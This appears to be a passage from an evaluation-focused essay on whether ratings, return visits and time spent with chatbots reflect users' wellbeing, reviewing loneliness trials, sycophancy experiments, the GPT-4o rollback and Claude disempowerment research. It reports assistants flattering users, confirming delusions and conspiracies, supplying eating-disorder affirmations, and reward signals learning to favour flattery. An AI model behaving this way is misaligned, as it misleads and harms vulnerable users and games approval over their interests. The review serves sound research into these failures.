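Other researchers found that chatbots relieve loneliness. The best-known experiments are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the reduction was about as large as after talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. This is good evidence that empathy mattered, because the people in these three groups all talked to a chatbot.

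In a longer study, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day for a week. The newspaper To Vima reports that loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among those who talked daily to an AI companion the researchers had built. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette article *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that the relief was temporary, and that people were no less lonely at the start of the next day than at the start of the first.

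The timing of a survey matters a great deal. Suppose a woman's loneliness score is 50 every morning and falls to 34 after each day's chat. A survey after each chat would show a 16-point benefit, while a survey each morning would show none. Both surveys would be accurate, and her temporary relief still has value.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argued in the same discussion that relief that wears off overnight suggests the technology is addictive, and that the companies running it have reason to encourage the habit. De Freitas thought the relief was worth celebrating, especially because the loneliest people benefited most, though he also wanted apps to push users towards other people. Needing to repeat something doesn't show that it is addictive or bad, since people also need to eat every day. It matters more whether the daily chat replaces time with people, and one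 week is too short to tell.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to chat daily with a supportive bot called Sam, text an unfamiliar fellow student, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood than those who wrote in the journal. But loneliness fell by only 2% in both groups, compared with 9% among students who texted another student, according to The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?*.

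The students' later habits provide a small test of return visits as a proxy for welfare. Those who had texted a person were the most likely to continue after the study, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. Ranking the three activities by continued use therefore puts the best one for loneliness first, but it also puts the chatbot above the journal, even though the two had done equally little for loneliness. A company that used this measure to compare only its own chatbot with a journal would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot helped more.

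Longer use of a companion chatbot didn't clearly help either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games for the same time, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two. This desire could lead them to call a friend or to go back to the chatbot, so an evaluator can't count it as a gain without knowing which they did.

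Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people, and that chatbots could still be valuable to more isolated groups such as elderly adults. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness declined in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot. This is encouraging, but Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group.

### A famous correlation from a randomised trial

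In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week trial of ChatGPT. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, but the researchers hadn't randomised how much people used it, so this finding doesn't establish that heavier use made them lonelier. Fortune (2025) suggested that it did, reporting that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

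In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. They report no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

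Participants chose how long to chat. If lonely people turn to a chatbot more often, heavy users will be lonelier on average even if every conversation makes them feel slightly better. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, written jointly by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, acknowledges that the findings about duration of use don't establish causation. It also reports that voice use was associated with better wellbeing when brief and worse outcomes when heavy. That comparison has the same problem, because participants also chose how much to use voice.

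Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* notes that the trial had no control group. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it. It provides some evidence that a more engaging voice does no great harm over a month, but almost none about the link between minutes of use and loneliness. The abstention trial gives further reason to doubt that the minutes themselves make people lonely. If they did, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, and they didn't.

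### Warmer replies

Chatbot companies can make an assistant friendlier in the hope that people will like it more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of doing so on 2,028 British adults. They altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a *steering vector*, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that can be applied at different strengths. At one extreme the model was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Participants talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated each conversation and answered questionnaires on their psychological health before and after the trial.

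On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the *relationship-seeking* versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the *relationship-avoiding* ones, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, partly because participants came to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. A one-day release test would have found almost three times the advantage that remained after a month.

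Kirk and colleagues were especially interested in whether "liking" and "wanting" would diverge, as they can in addiction. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. That sadness increased over the month in every group, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as those versions became less appealing. At the end, people who had used them were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a deployed product, wanting would probably show up as return visits, which could hold steady or rise while users enjoyed each visit less.

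Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The warmer versions remained more engaging throughout. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. There was about one extra case of this for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

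Warmth had no discernible effect on welfare. Emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Warmth raised likeability by 5.4 points, so this interval limits the link between likeability and emotional health to about 0.01 standard deviations per point in either direction. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 higher with the warmer versions, but the interval again included zero. People did feel better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this boost also faded over the weeks.

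Kirk and colleagues randomised the topic too. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. This gives some support to the idea that a month of personal conversations explains the French trial's result, whatever the chatbot's character. To test whether emotional conversations were harmful or just less useful than political ones, the researchers also looked at another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People who discussed emotions for a month ended up about as well as this group, which suggests a missed benefit more than a harm. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

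### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is another way to raise approval, and its results look worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about conflicts with other people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single AI reply. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower average answers were with the sycophantic AI.

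| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. For people discussing their own conflicts, the figures imply that average willingness to apologise or make amends was roughly 4.4 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI and 4.9 with the non-sycophantic one. Yet the sycophantic AI was rated higher for quality, at about 5.6 against 5.1, and trust and intention to return were also higher for it.

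In the live experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an AI that sided with users to one that criticised them, and it had no group with a neutral AI or without an AI. The result could mean that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, that criticism makes them more willing, or both. An evaluator choosing between a flattering assistant and a balanced one can't tell from this result how much the choice would affect users' willingness to apologise.

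Willingness to repair a conflict is also a debatable measure of the user's welfare. In the imagined conflicts, online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. The real conflicts were deliberately more ambiguous, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow them to see whether they apologised or whether the relationship suffered.

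In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), even though they spent just as much time with other people.

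Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI which always understands makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. As evidence, users of the sycophantic AI felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction. They had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so another trial needs to confirm the finding. In their separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes, but it gives some reason to think that the critic in their experiments contributed to the gap they found.

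When the researchers let another 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. The trial with the neutral comparison resembles the choice between versions A and B described at the start, where A got more approval but B had better results later. In that trial, an evaluator who counted only the users' verdicts would have released the version that left people less satisfied with their friends and family.

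### The sign of each link

Whether higher approval goes with better or worse wellbeing seems to depend on what raised the approval. When an assistant gained approval by agreeing with people, the evidence points to worse attitudes towards others and less satisfying social lives. Warmth raised approval but had no measurable effect on psychological health after a month, and empathetic listening relieved loneliness for a day.

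But the trials don't test the most common good reason for users to approve of an assistant, which is that it does its job better. None of them randomly assigned people a more or less accurate assistant and then tracked their wellbeing. Researchers chose to study flattery and companionship because they were worried about them, so the average result across these studies probably understates the link between approval and wellbeing for an update that fixes bugs or corrects medical advice.

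The trials don't justify putting a positive weight on minutes of use or return visits as signs of lasting social wellbeing. Removing AI reduced loneliness slightly, adding personal conversations increased loneliness, and the other trials lasting two weeks or more found no clear benefit. The weight could still be positive for other parts of welfare, such as time saved on a tax return, which a loneliness scale doesn't measure. It could also be more strongly negative for features designed to prolong conversations, which none of these trials tested directly.

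Even if we measured the effects of a few changes perfectly, we could predict little about the next one. Suppose three trials of three different changes found links of −0.2, 0 and +0.1, with no error at all. The average is slightly negative, but if such links follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth change would run from about −0.8 to +0.7. That is why researchers needed many trials to validate blood pressure. So far, only a few trials have tested approval, and they used different outcomes and chatbots.

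Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that emotionally expressive conversations were concentrated among relatively few users. If prolonged use badly harmed one user in a hundred, a product with 100 million users would have a million such users. An experiment with 300 people in each group would have only about three per group, too few to change the average noticeably or to distinguish the harm from chance.

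## User ratings compared with what followed in deployed assistants

Logs from a deployed assistant cover far more people than any trial. OpenAI has published an account of the GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and then withdrew. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, have compared users' ratings with the content of more than half a million conversations.

### From a thumbs-up reward to a rollback

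Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI hoped they would improve the model's use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The combined model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet use their work. The company had to choose between good test results and a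 few testers' impressions, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. User feedback was among the evidence staff had watched over the weekend, so it helped to reveal the problem as well as to hide it. Users can explain in a complaint what is wrong with a model, but an average thumbs rating doesn't include that detail.

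OpenAI describes the weight of each signal in words, without giving numbers:

| Signal | Role before the rollback | Role OpenAI announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings as a training reward | A new signal that helped to dilute the main reward | Heavy weight on long-term satisfaction |
| Offline evaluations | Good results supported the launch | Broader tests, including tests for sycophancy |
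| A/B test | Good results decided the launch | Good results are no longer enough |
| Expert testers' impressions | The company overruled their doubts | Doubts can block a launch |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Mostly tracked progress | Bad results can block a launch |

OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Whether this is a good rule depends on how well testers can tell bad updates from good ones. If they feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 45% of good ones, their unease only doubles the odds that an update is bad. If they feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 5% of good ones, it multiplies the odds by 18. To learn which case is closer to the truth, OpenAI would need more than a single failure. It would need a record of testers' doubts about many updates, including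 those that turned out well.

### What outsiders can confirm

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account a few days later, it said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It added that the model's memory of a user had also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither statement reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

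The model's behaviour is easier to confirm, because anyone with an account could test it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it provided.

Accounts differ on what happened inside the company. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI had the correct diagnosis before launch and gave it too little weight, and it might have done the same with the result of an extra test for sycophancy. If OpenAI is right that testers only felt something was slightly off, they hadn't identified the problem,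 and a dedicated test could have made the difference.

Neither account shows how many users the update harmed, because nobody tracked how those users fared afterwards. The episode is evidence that a model can become more agreeable and more popular with users at the same time. Most of the evidence that agreeableness can leave people worse off comes from other sources, including the experiments on sycophantic advice.

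### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company tried to train sycophancy out of the model by scoring replies for it and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

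These are large reductions for a problem that experts had told Fortune (2025) would have no easy fix. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy, and a model trained on it could learn to avoid the phrases that a grader recognises as flattery while still telling people what they want to hear. Testing on real traffic helps because developers can't tune a model to a fixed set of prompts, but the grader can still miss some kinds of sycophancy. The tests also don't show whether users of the less sycophantic model fared better.

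OpenAI also kept using feedback in training. GPT-5 has a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The company trains the router continuously on how often users prefer the resulting responses, when they switch models, and measured correctness. This seems less risky than rewarding the text of a reply because the router doesn't write replies, although it could learn to favour whichever model compliments users more.

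In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum on sensitive conversations with new tests for emotional reliance, a subject its release process had not covered in April. OpenAI said that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The test results measure conformity to the company's own standard, which clinicians helped it apply.

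*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving engaging chatbots in production, describes models that predict whether a user will click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their predictions agreed closely with those of the team's main preference model about which chatbot versions were better, but the models were unsuitable as training rewards. Users often gave no rating to a clarifying question and then clicked thumbs-up on the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to favour flattery.

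The share of thumbs-up clicks also varied by activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a predictor could score well by recognising the activity without assessing the reply. The team kept the predictors only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Ranking can still select the most flattering candidate, but it doesn't repeatedly train the model to write more flattering ones.

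### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might reduce people's control over their own lives. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, because someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may be as able as before to live by their values.

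A transcript rarely reveals what a person really values. The researchers therefore mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential of a conversation to disempower the user, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call *actualised* disempowerment. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, chosen at random whether or not users had rated them. Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential as rough fractions:

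| Form | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

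The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Its figures are probably too low, because people can act on advice, regret it and never tell the assistant.

A small Claude model filtered out conversations such as routine coding, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so. In a separate check, the filter wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The researchers also compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, each scored on seven scales. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise.

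The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. An average rating across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the conversations where the risk is greatest.

A large increase in harm would barely change the average rating. Suppose a new version doubled the share of users who adopt false beliefs, from 0.048% to 0.096%, and every additional person affected gave a thumbs-down. If everyone rated their conversations, approval would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points. With approval near 80%, an A/B test would need more than 10 million ratings per version to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

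### How users rated these conversations

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users may mostly rate conversations that go unusually well or badly, so the rates of disempowerment in the two samples aren't comparable. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares ratings of the flagged conversations with that baseline.

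| | Reality distortion | Value judgment distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | Above | Above | Above |
| Signs that it had happened | Above | Below | Below |

The top row is the clearest sign in these logs of a conflict between approval and welfare. The researchers found the same pattern in every domain, which counts against the innocent explanation that people rate conversations about their lives more generously than code that won't run. They couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. The randomised experiments on sycophancy help fill that gap, since participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher.

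The low ratings in the bottom row follow largely from how harm was defined. For value judgments and actions, the classifier counted harm as actualised only if the user expressed regret, discomfort or something similar about the assistant's influence, and people who have just done so are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The classifier didn't require regret for reality distortion, and most of the users affected expressed none.

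The timing of the rating also matters, because the classifier read only the part of each conversation before the rated reply and so missed any later regret. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote for them, and all come to regret it. Ninety click thumbs-up when they receive the draft, and the other ten come back to complain and click thumbs-down. The study could count the ninety as satisfied users with some disempowerment potential and only the ten as actualised cases, although all 100 regretted sending the message.

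The result for value judgments is especially uncertain. The main sample contained no actualised cases, and the researchers found no genuine examples when they looked for some to check their classifier against. Yet the comparison of ratings includes a below-baseline rate for this form, so the classifier must have flagged some rated conversations, although nobody had confirmed that it could recognise such a case.

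The share of thumbs-up ratings also grew over time, from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the same sample, especially after May 2025. An evaluator who had only the ratings would have seen steady progress, and there may well have been some. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, which would raise ratings and make personal conversations a larger share of those that people rate. This can't fully explain the rise in disempowerment potential, which also occurred within the high-risk topics. People may also have grown more comfortable asking for personal advice, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

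### Testing a preference model

Developers risk having a model trained to predict human preferences learn to reward these replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

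The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model picks the reply it scores highest out of N, so a larger N means stronger selection. The share of disempowering replies among its picks would rise with N if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them, but the share hardly changed.

This preference model was less of a problem than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect against sycophancy either. That fits OpenAI's claim that other reward signals had been restraining sycophancy before the April update. The test was limited, however. The conversations were artificial, and picking the best of 32 replies is mild optimisation compared with a full training run. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and such random errors make a real preference harder to detect.

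### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

An evaluator who counts a reply as harmful after the user approved of it seems to claim to know better than the user how the user should live. The logs partly support this objection. Anthropic stresses that users weren't passively manipulated, but asked questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

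In about 10% of the ChatGPT discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. One was a mental health professional who approved of ChatGPT's affirming style.

One of the preference model's test cases shows how an evaluator could go too far in labelling advice as disempowering. A user with a report due hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat something at once, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The judge classed the first reply as disempowering, though it's hard to see what a hungry, tired person loses by getting the answer they asked for. The preference model scored the first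 reply far higher, at 0.84 against −0.14.

In other cases, the user judges the same response twice, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between their own judgment and the user's. Someone might call a drafted message perfect, send it, and write the next day that they should have listened to their own intuition. *User Detection and Response Patterns* quotes a user who had been convinced by ChatGPT's sycophancy that a project would succeed, and later felt foolish for trusting it. The later judgment draws on knowledge of what happened, and an evaluator who sides with it is still deferring to the user. OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning.

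A user's later verdict on advice isn't always better than their first, because a considerate message can get a cruel reply and the sender may then regret good advice. Sharma and colleagues tried to allow for this by excluding informed choices that merely turned out badly, but a transcript doesn't always show which kind of regret a user has. People who are glad they sent a message have less reason to report back, so complaints alone would make the advice look worse than it was. An evaluator therefore needs to follow up a random sample of users, including those who never complained.

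OpenAI also responded by promising users more control, including a choice of personalities. This avoids imposing one manner on the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people given such a choice picked the sycophantic AI, and the researchers cite evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy. Users still choose a personality before they know how it will affect them.

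### When the user never sees the harm

Users' later judgments are not a reliable measure of welfare when the users have adopted false beliefs. In the Claude logs, people thanked the assistant for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and some went on to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most still believed in the conspiracy when the conversation ended, and users rated such conversations above average. If those beliefs last, these cases could count as successes in a satisfaction survey a month later, and a developer who trained on long-term satisfaction could make them more common.

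An evaluator who overrules the user's rating can still appeal to something the user wanted. A man who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him presumably wants to know the truth. If they aren't and the assistant says they are, it has failed him by his own standard, even if he never finds out. The same reasoning applied to the man who got a friendly, wrong answer about his medicines.

That argument works only if the evaluator knows the belief is false. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations with moderate reality distortion potential in which Claude confidently confirmed that a user's spouse was abusive, after hearing only one side. Some of those spouses may well have been abusive. Under the researchers' rules, confirming a correct suspicion doesn't count as actual distortion, but a classifier given only the transcript can't check whether the suspicion is correct. It can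 more easily judge whether the assistant was surer than the user's account justified. An evaluator could penalise unwarranted certainty without deciding whether the user was wrong, and an assistant could still help someone in real danger stay safe without claiming to know everything.

Families can sometimes reveal harm that users would not report, in a rating or otherwise. Anderson and colleagues discuss press reports of people who told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, while it kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the exchanges said the person had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that the delusion was real. But relatives give only one side of the story, and in a dispute about a marriage, the relative who objects to the chatbot's advice may be the person the advice was about.

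Changes in values are even harder to assess. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for months whether her partner treats her well enough. She gradually adopts its view of what she deserves, leaves him and has no regrets. She may have learned something about her own values, or she may have replaced them with the assistant's. The Claude study would not count this as actualised harm, because she never disowned the change. The researchers acknowledge the problem and compare it to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

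Here the evaluator can't point to a false belief or to regret, and the theories of welfare have different implications. A hedonist would ask how the user feels now. Someone who counts autonomy as a good would ask how she came to her new view, and might think she had lost something even if she was happier. A desire theorist would have to decide whether to count her old desires or her new ones. One way to reduce the conflict is to ask people how much moral guidance they want before the assistant can influence their answer. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, but someone who has come to rely on an assistant's judgment may also rely on it when answering the check-ins.

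## Time spent and return visits compared with reported wellbeing

An assistant's logs record how long each user stays and whether they come back, even if the user never clicks a rating. If using an assistant more made people better off, a company could judge new versions from records it already keeps. Researchers have compared people's use of an assistant with their reported wellbeing in observational studies.

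### Two surveys of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) reports on 2,192 Claude users surveyed in March, 624 of whom were surveyed again in September. Participants answered questions about their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and a version of Claude interviewed them. The researchers compared the answers with records from Claude.ai, the chat service, and Claude Code, a programming tool.

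How much people used Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing measures. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, this was true of minutes, active days, number of conversations and how long people had been users. People who spent more time in Claude Code were slightly more satisfied with their lives and more confident in their abilities. Income could explain this, since people who earn more may be both better able to pay for the tool and happier with their lives.

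With about 2,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.04 in either direction, so a strong overall relationship is unlikely. The study is much less informative about extreme use, because the heaviest 1% of users is at most 22 people. Anthropic did not find significantly lower wellbeing in this group, but its members could be about 0.4 standard deviations worse off than everyone else without the difference being statistically significant.

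Anthropic also asked whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use. Most said they did, although 38% sometimes used it out of habit when they had no real need. People who scored higher on this *intentional use* reported higher wellbeing:

| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with intentional use | Share of variation the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
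| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capabilities | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The comparison doesn't quite establish that how people use AI matters more than how much, because minutes came from account records, while people reported both their intentional use and their wellbeing themselves. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both. When the researchers allowed for this tendency, the correlations of intentional use with self-knowledge and relationships held up, but those with the other two wellbeing measures weakened. Life satisfaction is the closest of the four to welfare as a whole, and it had the weakest correlation with intentional use before the adjustment.

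Age may account for some of the rest. Average intentional use rose from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.50 among those aged 65 and over. Older participants also generally reported higher wellbeing, according to *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026). Intentional use and wellbeing would therefore correlate to some extent even if intentional use had no benefit.

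Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel disconnected may open it by reflex when they could have asked a friend. In both explanations, wellbeing affects use, but the company says it can't tell whether wellbeing affects use, use affects wellbeing, or something else affects both.

Anthropic is testing whether intentional use increases when users can discuss how they want to use Claude and Claude remembers their preferences. Even if it does, Anthropic would still have to find out whether users are better off, ideally by giving the feature to a random half of them and following both groups.

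### The fall in perceived capability

Between March and September, participants' average rating of their capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The other three measures didn't change significantly. The capability rating fell by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that the fall was smaller in each older age group and could be due to chance from age 35. People's agreement that they were gaining new skills and knowledge fell the most, by 0.12 points. Anthropic interprets this as a feeling of slower progress, not a loss of ability.

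Anthropic would not have noticed this change from usage figures. The company found no evidence that using Claude more or less explained it. If anything, people who increased their use felt slightly more capable, although this result was no longer significant after the study's broadest correction for multiple comparisons.

The timing may have mattered, because many young people start a course or job in September and may feel like beginners again. A comparison group of people the same age who didn't use Claude could have shown whether non-users' confidence fell too. Anthropic had no such group, but plans to include non-users in a new study of young people. About 70% of the original participants said their lives were going well or very well, much as in surveys of the general public. That comparison is approximate, because the surveys used different questions and scales.

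Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other weaknesses in the study. Participants were paid volunteers, with heavy users and subscribers overrepresented. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28% answered the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. This is a particular problem for a study of engagement, since it would miss people who left because Claude was making them miserable as well as those who left because it had solved their problem.

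Diario TI also notes that Anthropic sells the product it studied and that nobody outside the company reviewed the work. A finding that time spent does no harm is convenient for the company, though it also published the fall in perceived capability. Anthropic has announced a pilot programme to give outside researchers access to usage data, which would let them check the results.

### Companions on Character.AI

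Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 of its users, 244 of whom also shared their chats. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the study, reports that people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing. The relationship was strongest, at −0.47, when people named companionship as their main reason for use. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), heavy use was also associated with lower wellbeing among people with small offline social networks.

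The researchers found that people's stated reason for using a chatbot was a poor guide to how they used it, so a company that relied on that answer would have missed most of the companionship use. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Of those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that looked like companionship.

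Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A survey taken at one time can't establish that engaging with AI makes people lonelier, because people who are already lonely have more reason to look for a companion.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured *interaction intensity*, or how much chatting had become part of a person's everyday life. After adjusting for earlier wellbeing, it found that each standard deviation of intensity at the start predicted wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later. Half of this association came through continued heavy use, and the remaining direct association was too small to distinguish from zero.

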